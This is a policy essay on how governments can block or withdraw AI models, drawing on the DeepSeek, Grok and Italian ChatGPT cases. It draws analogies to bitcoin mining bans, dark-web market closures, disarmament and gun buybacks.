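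In South Korea, DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to local privacy law and suspended new downloads on 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website still worked. The privacy commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a Chinese company without their consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, and the app returned to the stores on 28 April. The commission had offered DeepSeek a definite way to resume downloads, which may partly explain why the company cooperated in South Korea but not in Italy.

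In May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending users' data to China or to withdraw its app from Germany. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. A store that receives such a notice must examine the complaint but does not have to remove the app. It can become liable if the violation is clear and it does nothing. This method is quick and doesn't need the operator's cooperation, but it leaves Apple and Google, both American companies, to decide whether a Chinese company has broken European law.

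These blocks also applied only to DeepSeek's own service. Anyone could download the weights of its main models, and other companies offered those models from servers outside China.

Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia blocked it the next day. Its regulator had already sent the company two notices and thought the replies relied too heavily on users to report abuse. In mid-January X, the social network that Grok is built into, announced that it would prevent Grok from undressing real people in pictures. Malaysia restored access on 23 January. Indonesia did so on 1 February but warned that it could block Grok again.

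Internet providers can block Grok's own website fairly easily. They can't block Grok separately within X because the connection is encrypted, so they would have to block all of X or rely on the company to switch off the feature. Neither government blocked X, so their success depended more on whether the company wanted to satisfy them than on how completely they had cut off Grok.

In every case that ended quickly, the authorities wanted changes that the operator could make without giving up the product. A national block is much less likely to work when the government wants the model withdrawn permanently. The operator then has nothing to gain by negotiating, and may leave its service open to anyone who finds a way around the block.

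### What Italians did when ChatGPT disappeared

The Italian block was sudden and applied to one country, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbours. The results depend heavily on what the economists measured.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, first looked at about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They found that releases (finished, published versions of a program) by Italian developers who had listed an employer or other organisation fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change.

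The two economists later replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared activity from Monday to Thursday of the week before the ban with activity on the same days of the week after it. If activity changed in Italy but not in the other three countries, the ban was the likely cause. This difference-in-differences design assumes that the four countries would otherwise have followed similar trends.

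They found no significant effect on Italian developers' overall output. On an average day, about 23% of users in the sample did some productive work on GitHub, and the ban changed this by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Italian developers' daily chance of closing an issue (a reported bug or task) did fall, by about half a percentage point, compared with an average of 1.4%.

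Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing these users down, but can't rule out the simpler explanation that it was distracting them. The effect shrank later in the week.

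By contrast, *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same ban, found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% in an analysis limited to the first week, before many people could have found a way around the block. The two studies' estimates are too far apart to show clearly whether the ban helped or harmed programmers. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time, few companies had built it into their work, and competing tools such as GitHub Copilot remained available. A block on a leading model in 2026 could be much more disruptive.

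The evidence that people tried to get around the ban is more consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. Google searches for a common type of circumvention tool were 52 points above this estimate on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week. Google's figures measure relative interest on a scale from 0 to 100, not the share of people searching, and people who search for a tool don't necessarily use it. The number of people using one specialised tool rose by about 9% over the week, while the number using a more common version of the same tool barely changed.

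The response was therefore fast, but the data do not measure how many people regained access to ChatGPT. Many employers forbid circumvention tools on their networks, which probably made the block more effective at work than at home. OpenAI also enforced the block itself. An operator that opposes a ban has no reason to turn away users who get past their internet provider's block, so a larger share of them would probably regain access.

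## Copies already downloaded and operators who move or hide

Blocking a service has no effect on a copy that someone runs on their own machine. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their best models, so few people have copies. But DeepSeek, Mistral and other developers publish theirs, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them without the developer's help. In the earlier example of ten operators, the government had not identified one of them. With open-weight models, there could be thousands of unidentified operators.

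### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because every copy was on its own machines or those of a few cloud companies. A developer that has published its weights doesn't know where all the copies are and can't reach them. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, which stops new downloads there but leaves existing copies working. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such removals significantly hinder many casual malicious users, but determined ones can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere.

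The developer of an open-weight model can't reliably repair downloaded copies either. Each user decides whether to install an update, and someone who wants the dangerous capability will keep the old version. By contrast, Anthropic's new filter applied to every user of Fable 5 as soon as the model returned.

Many of the copies have also been modified. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A withdrawal order would have to specify whether it covered these modified versions, and someone would have to identify them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes methods for inferring which base model a variant came from and for watermarking the weights in a way that survives modification. These methods could help a platform find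 altered copies on its own site, but not on a private disk that it can't examine.

Some users choose open weights because nobody can withdraw them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists as a benefit that providers can't change or discontinue a model their users depend on. The June suspension would not have affected a hospital running its own copy of an open model. According to the newspaper Al Bayan, California's officials concede in their shutdown proposal that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

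### Who can run the largest models

Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. Suppose a model's weights consist of 1.05 trillion numbers, called parameters, each stored in 4 bits, or half a byte. They take up 525 gigabytes. AI accelerators, the chips data centres use to run such models, often have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the operator needs at least seven to hold the weights. The operator also needs memory for the requests it is processing, so it would probably use a server with eight.

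Many large models use only a small part of their weights at a time. Mistral AI, a French developer, says its Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at once. This reduces the computation, but the machine still needs access to the complete weights, according to a guide from the software company Verdent. Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, says the model needs about 355 gigabytes of memory when its weights are stored at 4 bits each, and suggests using eight accelerators.

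Most people who download such a model therefore can't offer it to the public. They can rent the chips, but the cloud company can then cut them off. A hobbyist might get a very large model to run slowly on cheaper equipment, which could be enough for one patient user but not for a business with a hundred customers.

Mistral released smaller models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters alongside the large one. Thunder Compute estimates that these need only about 2 to 9 gigabytes and run on an ordinary computer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips take a year or less to match the best AI systems (*Open-weight models*), so a capability that needs a server today may run on a home computer next year.

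### How long a withdrawal keeps a capability scarce

Even if a government withdraws a closed model, an open one may soon match its capabilities. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models released since January 2026 lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of capabilities. The gap may be longer for cyberattacks, the main worry in the Fable 5 case. In July, AISI measured that gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch put it at six to seven months.

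Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, one would match it between October 2026 and January 2027, whether or not the government had withdrawn it. Withdrawing a model at launch therefore keeps its capabilities scarce for a few months, but withdrawing it in its second year probably wouldn't, because open models would already have caught up.

These estimates could be too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Commerce Department's CAISI thought that GLM-5.2, the open model AISI rated highest, was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the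 strongest closed American models.

The lag may also grow because Chinese companies, which make most of the leading open models, are becoming more cautious. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models and that Alibaba announced its latest Qwen model without releasing the weights. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on advanced models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the thresholds include training with 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. If the final rules stop companies from publishing the best weights, withdrawing a closed American model would keep its capabilities scarce for longer.

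AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A withdrawal may be worthwhile if it gives software companies six more months to speed up the delivery of fixes, but it only postpones the danger if nobody uses the time.

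### China's ban on bitcoin mining

No government has tried to shut down a popular open-weight model, so the best evidence comes from other dispersed activities, such as Bitcoin mining, which the Chinese government banned in June 2021. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that process the currency's transactions, and they earn new coins in return. Like AI operators, they depend on machines that use a lot of electricity, and they could move these machines abroad or hide them.

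China had about half of the world's Bitcoin mining capacity before the ban, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. The later figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which estimates each country's share of the network's computing power.

| Country | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| China | About 0% | 21.11% |
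| United States | 35.40% | 37.84% |
| Kazakhstan | 18.10% | 13.22% |
| Russia | 11.23% | 4.66% |
| Canada | 9.55% | 6.48% |

China's share was already 22.29% in September. It then fell slightly because mining grew faster elsewhere, but the same figures imply that Chinese capacity increased by about 30% between September and January.

The United States gained the most. Its share had already doubled in the first half of 2021, from about 11% to 22%, so the ban explains only part of its growth. Kazakhstan attracted many of the miners who left China, but its electricity supply couldn't meet the demand. After repeated power cuts, the government raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones, and mining there declined.

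The Cambridge researchers themselves say their location data are doubtful. The data come from mining pools, groups of miners who combine computing power and share the proceeds, and individual miners can disguise where they are. The figures place about 5% of the world's mining in Germany and Ireland together, although the researchers know of no significant mining in either country. It is also hard to see how miners could have built a fifth of the world's capacity in secret in one month. The researchers think many miners never stopped, but pretended to be abroad in July and August and became less careful once they felt safer.

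The ban did switch off many machines, though. The network's total computing power, which doesn't depend on where miners claim to be, fell to 57 exahashes (billions of billions of calculations) per second on 27 June. By 21 December it was back to 194, close to its level before the ban. The ban therefore probably removed more than half of China's share of mining, but after six months it had hardly any effect on the world total.

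A government that wants to save electricity at home gains when cryptocurrency miners move abroad, but one that fears cyberattacks gains much less when an AI operator moves, because attackers can use the model from abroad. AI operators can also leave faster than miners, who had to ship their machines or buy new ones. An AI operator only has to send the model's weights abroad and rent chips there, if any are available.

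An AI business, however, is harder to hide than a bitcoin mining operation. The bitcoin network pays miners the same whether or not anyone knows who they are. A company that sells access to a model has to find customers, and officials can find the company the same way customers do. Mining is therefore a better guide to people who run a model for themselves than to those who sell access to it.

### Closing the online drug markets

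Drug markets on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides its users' identities, depend on customers. Buyers can't sue a vendor who cheats them, so they rely on other buyers' ratings. The FBI closed the best-known market, Silk Road, in 2013, and an international police operation closed its successor the following year. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who found that total trade on such markets grew after both closures. The sociologist Isak Ladegaard linked the growth to press coverage, which may have served as free advertising.

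IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018) recounts how German officers arrested the two administrators of a market called Hansa in 2017 and Dutch police secretly took it over. On 5 July the FBI shut down AlphaBay, a much larger market, without announcing that it was responsible. Many of AlphaBay's users moved to Hansa, where the Dutch police were reading their messages and collecting their addresses. The police closed Hansa on 20 July and revealed that they had run it for 27 days.

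Much of the trade still moved to other markets. Dream Market, the largest remaining one, had been gaining about 20 users a day but gained more than 60 a day from July, and its membership nearly doubled over the first nine months of the year. Listings on some surviving markets rose by nearly 30% in the week after the closures, according to IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost*, though total sales appeared to have fallen. AlphaBay had claimed over 40,000 vendors and 200,000 buyers by the US government's count, far more than reappeared on Dream Market.

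Van Wegberg and Verburgh traced the 220 vendors who joined Dream Market in July and August. About 40% had come from AlphaBay, 2% from Hansa and 8% from both, while half had no known history. The researchers suspect that some of those with no known history were established vendors who had given up their names and ratings because they feared the police knew them. Others may have been new. The paper later gives a conflicting figure of 131 vendors from the two closed markets, or 60% of the total.

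Hansa was a much smaller market with fewer vendors to lose, so its small number does not by itself show that the secret takeover worked. Chua (2021) offers better evidence by measuring how much extra business a good reputation brought. When buyers trust vendors less, they should prefer the ones with the best ratings. He found that this advantage grew significantly after the police impersonated a market's administrators, but not after an ordinary closure. The takeover therefore seems to have damaged trust in markets that the police had never interfered with.

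Customers of an illegal AI host would have to trust it in a similar way. They can't easily tell whether it runs the promised model or a cheaper one, whether it stores their requests, or whether it belongs to the police. A government could exploit this doubt, but running such a host itself would mean keeping the withdrawn model in use. That might be acceptable for 27 days with a moderately dangerous model, but hardly with one that helped people build weapons.

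Police can also prepare for operators to move elsewhere. *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* found that vendors' earlier moves between dark-web markets predicted where they went after a police operation. If customers of one AI host usually turn to the same two competitors when it fails, officials should have orders ready for all three.

### When dispersed operators stop

Operators are easier to find when they need a lot of electricity or specialised equipment. Large mining sites use enough electricity for a power company to notice, and the miners who stayed in China often turned to small, scattered sites and off-grid power. Hosting the 1.05-trillion-parameter model requires costly accelerators and a data centre, but running a 3-billion-parameter model uses no more electricity than playing a video game.

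A host that hides well enough to escape the police will also lose most of its potential customers. Drug markets might have lost theirs too if buyers had not been willing to go to so much trouble. Most businesses that use AI to draft letters or sort invoices would not take a comparable risk, because they can switch to a permitted model that is almost as good.

A lawful alternative may encourage compliance more than any penalty. Bitcoin miners could operate legally in Texas or Kazakhstan, which probably persuaded many of the larger companies to leave China rather than go underground. Drug buyers had no legal substitute, and their trade kept coming back. If a government withdraws one open model but leaves comparable ones available, most users should cooperate. Banning every open model above a certain capability would give many more people a reason to hide.

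| | Bitcoin mining | Drug markets | Large open model | Small open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous inputs | Machines and electricity | Few | A server with about eight accelerators | None |
| Need for customers | None | High | High for a host, none for private use | None for private use |
| Lawful alternative | Mining abroad | None for most buyers | Usually another model | Usually another model |

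One closure is seldom enough. After each Silk Road shutdown, vendors had months to rebuild elsewhere before the police acted again. The 2017 operation damaged trust more because the police also closed the first market people fled to, but those who remained could still move to Dream Market. With AI hosts, a government would need to act again every few weeks at first and keep looking after the publicity faded. This would require permanent staff, and the cost may be hard to justify if open models catch up within a year anyway.

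### Is closing the large hosts enough?

Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that nobody can embargo model weights like equipment or remove them like radios. A ban on downloading them may be unlawful in the United States, and every limit Congress has enacted on Chinese models applies to the government's own purchases and devices. Even physical equipment has been hard to remove. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment in rural telephone networks, but approved costs grew to almost $5 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

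Others think a government can achieve most of what it wants without finding every copy. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish the weights but argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models but says the companies that provide access to the models are often best placed to act. These companies can be found without much difficulty. For example, the licence for Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, so Moonshot should have a list of those that comply.

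In late summer 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. By mid-October the government had imposed no general ban and had not put the leading Chinese developers on its export blacklist over their models, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

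An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a large open model has a million users. Twenty big hosts serve 900,000 of them, and 400 organisations with their own machines serve the other 100,000. The government closes all twenty hosts. Four fifths of their users switch to a permitted model, and the other 180,000 look for another host. The 400 organisations can take only 50,000 of them, so 150,000 people still use the model, 85% fewer than before.

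Suppose 1,000 of the original million users wanted the model for cyberattacks. They will search harder and pay more than anyone else, so most of them may be among the 50,000 who find a new host. Some may rent chips and run their own copy. The government would have stopped 850,000 people from using the model, almost all of them harmless, while barely reducing the number of attackers.

Closing the large hosts reduces dangers that grow with the number of ordinary users, such as a model giving bad medical advice. It also hinders criminals who lack the skill or money to find another copy. It does little against a well-funded group that already has the weights, and could even help such a group, because a large host can monitor requests and ban attackers, while a hidden one has no reason to. If the large hosts are willing to filter dangerous requests, restricting a model may protect the public better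 than withdrawing it.

For a small model that runs on a home computer, even this limited success is unlikely once many people have downloaded it. Removing the files from the main platforms costs little and will stop some casual users. Beyond that, the government would do better to spend its money on fixing the weaknesses the model can exploit than on searching for copies.

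## What disarmament teaches about guarantees and compensation

Investigators will never reach most holders of a small model, so a government that wants the copies gone has to persuade the holders to give them up. Governments have tried to get armies, rebels and gun owners to surrender their weapons in return for money, political concessions or a promise of safety. Armed groups have often refused seemingly generous terms because they feared what the other side would do once they were defenceless.

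### The commitment problem

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so some bargain would usually leave both better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons why leaders fail to find it. One is that each side hides or exaggerates its strength to get better terms. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides may prefer a bargain to war, but one of them can't credibly promise to keep it.

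The problem is especially severe when the bargain requires one side to disarm. A government offers terms to an armed group because the group has weapons. Once the group disarms, it can't punish a broken promise, so it may refuse terms that it would accept if it expected them to last. Even a sincere government can't bind its successors. Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

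Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that several kinds of war share one cause, a large and rapid shift in power. An invented example shows why speed matters. A government and a rebel group divide an income of 100 a year for ten years. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all the income, but the war permanently destroys a fifth of it. Fighting is worth 40 a year to each side on average, or 400 over ten years, and peace would save 200 for them to share.

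Suppose the rebels disarm at once and their chance of winning a war falls to 10%. Fighting would then be worth only 8 a year to them, and the government would have no reason to pay them more than that. Even if it gave them the whole 100 in the first year, they could count on only 172 in total, so they would rather fight while they are still armed, which is worth 400 to them.

Now suppose the rebels disarm gradually and their chance of winning falls by five percentage points a year. The government can keep the peace by paying them 76 in the first year, 68 in the second and so on down to 4 in the last. The payments add up to 400, as much as the rebels could expect from fighting, and the government keeps 600 instead of 400. If it missed a payment, the rebels would still have enough weapons to leave it worse off than if it had paid.

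Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, doubts that gradual steps are enough. However slowly a group disarms, it eventually becomes unable to defend itself, and its opponent only has to wait until then. In the example, suppose the rebels cannot fight without the weapons due in the fifth year. They would need 144 to give them up, but the government has only 100 that year.

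An operator may face a milder version of this problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence, but extending it to companies under a withdrawal order is an inference. An operator that has switched off its model and lost its customers has less to bargain with, so officials could add new conditions for the model's return. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the June controls after lifting them. Someone who comes forward about a downloaded copy at home takes a different risk, because they identify themselves to the authorities and could be prosecuted.

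### Civil wars with and without a guarantor

Walter proposes that an outside power promise to protect both sides while they disarm. She tested the idea on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990, and counted a settlement as successful only if it lasted at least five years. A guarantee could range from a foreign leader's public promise to a force of 10,000 soldiers or more.

| | Lasting settlement | Victory for one side |
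|---|---|---|
| Negotiations with an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Negotiations without one | 2 | 9 |
| No serious negotiations | 0 | 24 |

The two settlements without a guarantee, in Colombia and Yemen, fit the theory fairly well. Neither side in those wars had a large standing army to disband, so neither had to go through a period when it couldn't defend itself. Elsewhere, negotiators often agreed on land or elections and then failed to agree on who would control the soldiers in the meantime. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the rebel movements in Rhodesia, said he would rather have the army than a majority in parliament.

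Six guaranteed settlements are a small sample, and at least one is doubtful. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, although historians usually date the end of the Lebanese civil war to 1990. Some of the guarantees were also more like occupations. Syria sent about 30,000 soldiers to Lebanon, which may have stopped the fighting without making anyone's promises more believable.

The more serious criticism is that outside powers may choose easy cases. If they offer guarantees only when peace is already likely, guaranteed settlements will succeed more often even if the guarantees do nothing. Walter therefore looked separately at the 17 wars with serious negotiations and found the same pattern. She also found cases in which the sides agreed on terms but the promised protection never came. After Uganda's 1985 accord, for example, Britain and Canada declined to join a peacekeeping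 force, and the parties never carried out the terms.

This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because Britain and Canada may have declined because they expected the accord to fail. Twenty years after Walter's article, Dwyer noted in *Window for Peace* (2017) that nobody had systematically studied how such guarantees come about. Some evidence suggests the opposite bias. Virginia Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University, found that peacekeepers after the Cold War tended to go where peace was hardest to keep, and that their presence still greatly reduced the risk of renewed war. Outside protection therefore probably helps, but the perfect record for guarantees in Walter's article probably exaggerates how much.

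It is less certain that the protection has to be armed. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether a settlement needs forceful guarantees. El Salvador's government and rebels made a lasting peace in 1992 under a UN mission of observers and police, with no combat troops.

Walter's own cases suggest that a weak guarantee can work if the settlement leaves each side some power of its own. In 1972, Sudan's southern rebels accepted little more than the personal promise of the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, as a guarantee, but they also got a regional government with its own revenue and half the posts in the army's southern command. In Rhodesia, about 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers supervised the transition, and many rebels assembled near the border so that they could escape if the government's forces attacked. White settlers could also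 escape, because they could keep British citizenship.

### Iraq in 2003

The American-led occupation of Iraq dissolved the Iraqi army before deciding what to offer its members. American planners had meant to keep much of the army. According to *Occupying Iraq* (2009), a RAND Corporation history, American commanders had too few troops to hold large numbers of prisoners, so they urged Iraqi soldiers to go home. By 17 April 2003 no organised Iraqi unit was left.

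On 23 May, Paul Bremer, who headed the occupation government in Iraq, signed the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Dissolution of Entities* (2003). The order abolished the defence ministry and all the armed forces, and dismissed everyone they employed as of 16 April. It promised a termination payment but left Bremer to decide the amount. Senior members of the ruling Ba'ath Party would get nothing, and the order treated every officer ranked colonel or above as a senior member unless he could show otherwise.

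Estimates of how many people this affected vary. Bremer wrote that about 230,000 officers and sergeants had lost their jobs. RFE/RL (2003) counted about 200,000 regular soldiers and 300,000 conscripts and reservists. The career soldiers mattered most because they had lost their livelihood and most still had their weapons.

Former soldiers protested in several cities, and on 15 June Bremer warned the Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that they were a significant threat. Eight days later, in *Good News for Iraqi Soldiers* (2003), the Coalition Provisional Authority announced monthly stipends for career soldiers who renounced violence and the Ba'ath Party. The stipends were slightly below their old pay. The Authority scheduled the first payments for 15 July, 53 days after the order and 90 days after the date of dismissal, though RAND dates them to early July. By one Monday in August, officials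 in Baghdad had paid 113,000 people a total of $6.8 million, about $60 each, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The Line Stretches Nearly a Mile for Military Stipends in Baghdad*.

Some of the delay was hard to avoid, since the occupation authorities did not have the army's personnel roster until mid-June. But Iraqi officers working with an American colonel, Paul Hughes, had already registered 137,000 former soldiers. Officials could have started with that list, but some initially resisted paying men who had just been their enemies.

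The UK's Iraq Inquiry points out that nothing in the order stopped former soldiers from applying to join the new army. But the occupation authorities planned to train only 12,000 soldiers in the first year, one place for every nineteen career soldiers they had dismissed. A separate programme to help the former soldiers find civilian work collapsed after a bomb destroyed the UN's Baghdad headquarters in August and the organisation running the programme had to leave.

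Bremer and his security adviser, Walter Slocombe, argued that the army had already dissolved itself and that looters had left no barracks for it to return to. They also thought that bringing back Saddam Hussein's mostly Sunni officer corps would have alarmed other Iraqis. Hughes and other American officers believed that most soldiers would have answered a recall.

It is also uncertain how much the order contributed to the insurgency. The organised protests stopped once the occupation authorities announced the stipends, and American military intelligence no longer listed former officers as a threat. But at the time, insurgents were offering young men $100 to kill an American soldier, twice the monthly stipend of an ordinary Iraqi soldier. RAND found no record of how many of the men who accepted had served in the army, and concluded only that financial uncertainty may well have contributed.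 Bremer had also removed about 30,000 senior Ba'ath members from public jobs a week before he dissolved the army, which makes the effects of the two orders hard to separate.

A narrower, safer conclusion is that soldiers who had gone home as the Americans asked began to protest when they heard nothing definite about their pay, and that a modest stipend ended the protests. Announcing the stipend on the day of the order would have cost little more.

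### Northern Ireland from 1998 to 2010

Disarmament in Northern Ireland took years and came in stages, each tied to political change. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) had fought to unite the province with Ireland. Unionists, who wanted it to stay in the United Kingdom, wanted the IRA to disarm before its political ally, Sinn Féin, joined talks. The *Mitchell Report* (1996), by an international panel under former US senator George Mitchell, concluded that no paramilitary group would disarm before talks.

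The British and Irish governments created an independent commission in September 1997 to oversee disarmament, with a legal mandate in both countries, according to the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning's *Initial Report*. The Belfast Agreement followed in April 1998. Each stage gave both sides something, though often less than they had hoped.

| Stage | What republicans received | What unionists received |
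|---|---|---|
| April 1998 | Early release of prisoners and a share in a future government | Northern Ireland's place in the UK for as long as a majority wanted it, and a target of two years for disarmament |
| December 1999 to May 2000 | Ministers in the new government, which London suspended in February and restored in May | IRA contact with the commission, then a promise to put its weapons beyond use |
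| October and November 2001 | Removal of some army watchtowers and a return to shared government | The first IRA weapons put beyond use |
| October 2003 | A date for new elections | A third act of disarmament, with few details |
| July 2005 to July 2007 | Large troop cuts and an end to the army's role in policing | The end of the IRA's campaign and the last of its known weapons |
| 2007 to 2010 | A restored government, and later local control of policing and justice | Sinn Féin's acceptance of the police |

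The commission could verify disarmament but not compel it, and the University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix database suggests that unionists distrusted it for this reason. The commission also kept the details secret. When it reported on the first act of disarmament in 2001, it called the event significant but mentioned only "a quantity of arms" (*Commission report in full*, The Irish Times). In 2003 the leading unionist politician, David Trimble, insisted on a clear and transparent report, as the Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament* recounts, and the planned return to shared government fell through.

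Secrecy also protected the groups that disarmed. The commission omitted its weapons inventory even from its final report in 2011, because it feared that publishing the details might encourage attacks on those groups. The law also kept prosecutors from using surrendered weapons as evidence against the people who handed them in. Without these protections, fewer groups might have taken part.

The IRA's last act of decommissioning, in September 2005, was more convincing. Nieminen, de Chastelain and Sens (2005), in *Decommissioning of IRA Weapons*, reported that their inventory of the weapons matched estimates from the security forces of both countries. A Protestant and a Catholic clergyman also watched.

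A second body, the Independent Monitoring Commission, reported on paramilitary violence and on whether the British government was withdrawing its forces as promised. According to the commission (2011), troop numbers fell from just over 14,100 in 24 bases in 2004 to 4,275 in 13 bases in 2007. The IRA could therefore see the other side reducing its strength too. The commission cost about £6.2 million over seven years, very little compared with keeping thousands of soldiers in the province.

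The process was slow and incomplete. The IRA finished disarming more than five years after the original target, and the main loyalist groups, which had fought on the unionist side, gave up weapons only in 2009 and 2010. The Independent Monitoring Commission attributed much of the difference to the IRA's firm leadership, which the loyalists lacked. Paramilitaries murdered 21 people during the commission's seven years, and republican groups that rejected the peace killed some of them.

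The sequence also does not prove that concessions persuaded the IRA. By 2005 the IRA was also under strong pressure from the Irish and American governments, especially after a £26.5 million bank robbery that the police blamed on it. But it disarmed without a foreign army to protect it, which would be unlikely in a full civil war under Walter's theory. Northern Ireland's conflict never killed the thousand people a year that she required for inclusion in her data, and Sinn Féin's votes gave republicans influence that they kept after the IRA disarmed.

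### Paying people to stop

Iraq's experience suggests that former fighters respond to money, but the evidence from studies of individual fighters is less clear. Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein surveyed 1,043 former fighters in Sierra Leone in 2003, the year after its civil war ended. An internationally funded programme had disarmed more than 70,000 people there and offered them cash and job training. Humphreys and Weinstein found little evidence that fighters who took part were more likely than those who didn't to break with their old factions, find work or win their neighbours' acceptance. The brutality of a fighter's unit predicted acceptance much better than participation did.

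Fighters had not joined the programme at random, so those who stayed out may have needed less help. Humphreys and Weinstein also acknowledge that the programme could have made the whole country safer, which would have helped participants and non-participants alike. Sierra Leone's peace lasted, but around 17,000 UN peacekeepers were there at the mission's peak, and they may have contributed more to that peace than the training did.

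Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan's randomised study in Liberia gives more encouraging evidence about payment, especially future payment. It examined a programme that offered farm training and supplies to former fighters and other men at high risk of crime. Men who received the offer shifted some of their working hours away from illegal activities. Those who had not received their supplies and were still expecting cash instead cut their illegal work most and showed the least interest in fighting as mercenaries in a nearby war, presumably because they feared losing the money.

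Gun buybacks are a closer comparison for small businesses and private holders of AI models, because most owners were ordinary people who had bought their guns legally. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and paid owners to surrender them. By the end of the scheme in 1997, they had handed in about 640,000 guns, roughly a fifth of the country's total, for about A$300 million.

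Nobody knows how many banned guns Australians kept, because several states had not previously registered rifles and shotguns. In 2016 the country's criminal intelligence agency estimated that at least 260,000 illegal guns were in circulation, including some that owners should have registered or surrendered after 1996. People handed in another 57,000 guns during a national amnesty in 2017, although the government paid nothing for them.

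New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons after a gunman murdered 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in March 2019. Owners had until December to hand them in for compensation or have them modified. They handed in or modified about 61,000 guns, and the government paid roughly NZ$100 million. It had the same difficulty knowing how many banned guns remained, because estimates of the original number ranged from 55,000 to 240,000. The lowest estimate was evidently too low, and if the highest was right, owners kept about three quarters of the guns.

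Both schemes combined payment with a ban, so their results don't show how many guns owners would have handed in for payment alone. Most of the guns probably came from owners who posed little danger, since a criminal who wants a gun has little reason to sell it to the police.

### Applying this to AI operators

None of these studies concerns AI, so any lessons for operators are inferences. The best-supported lesson is that on the day the government issues an order, it should announce what operators will get in return. A small business that runs a licensed model needs to know at once which substitute it may use and whether anyone will pay for the switch. If a ban closes a whole company, its engineers need lawful work, because they know how to rebuild the system elsewhere.

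It could also help if the government and the operator took steps in turn. The government could publish the tests a model must pass to return to service once the operator had listed the model's copies, and set a date for its decision once the operator had let in outside testers. Even if an urgent danger meant switching the model off first, the two sides could still work towards its return this way.

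Someone both sides trust would have to track these promises. An independent body could report whether the operator had switched off the system and whether officials had met their deadlines. For private holders, the most useful protection might be a promise that no one will use a surrendered copy as evidence against them. The government would have to put that in law, because a promise from officials would not bind a later prosecutor.

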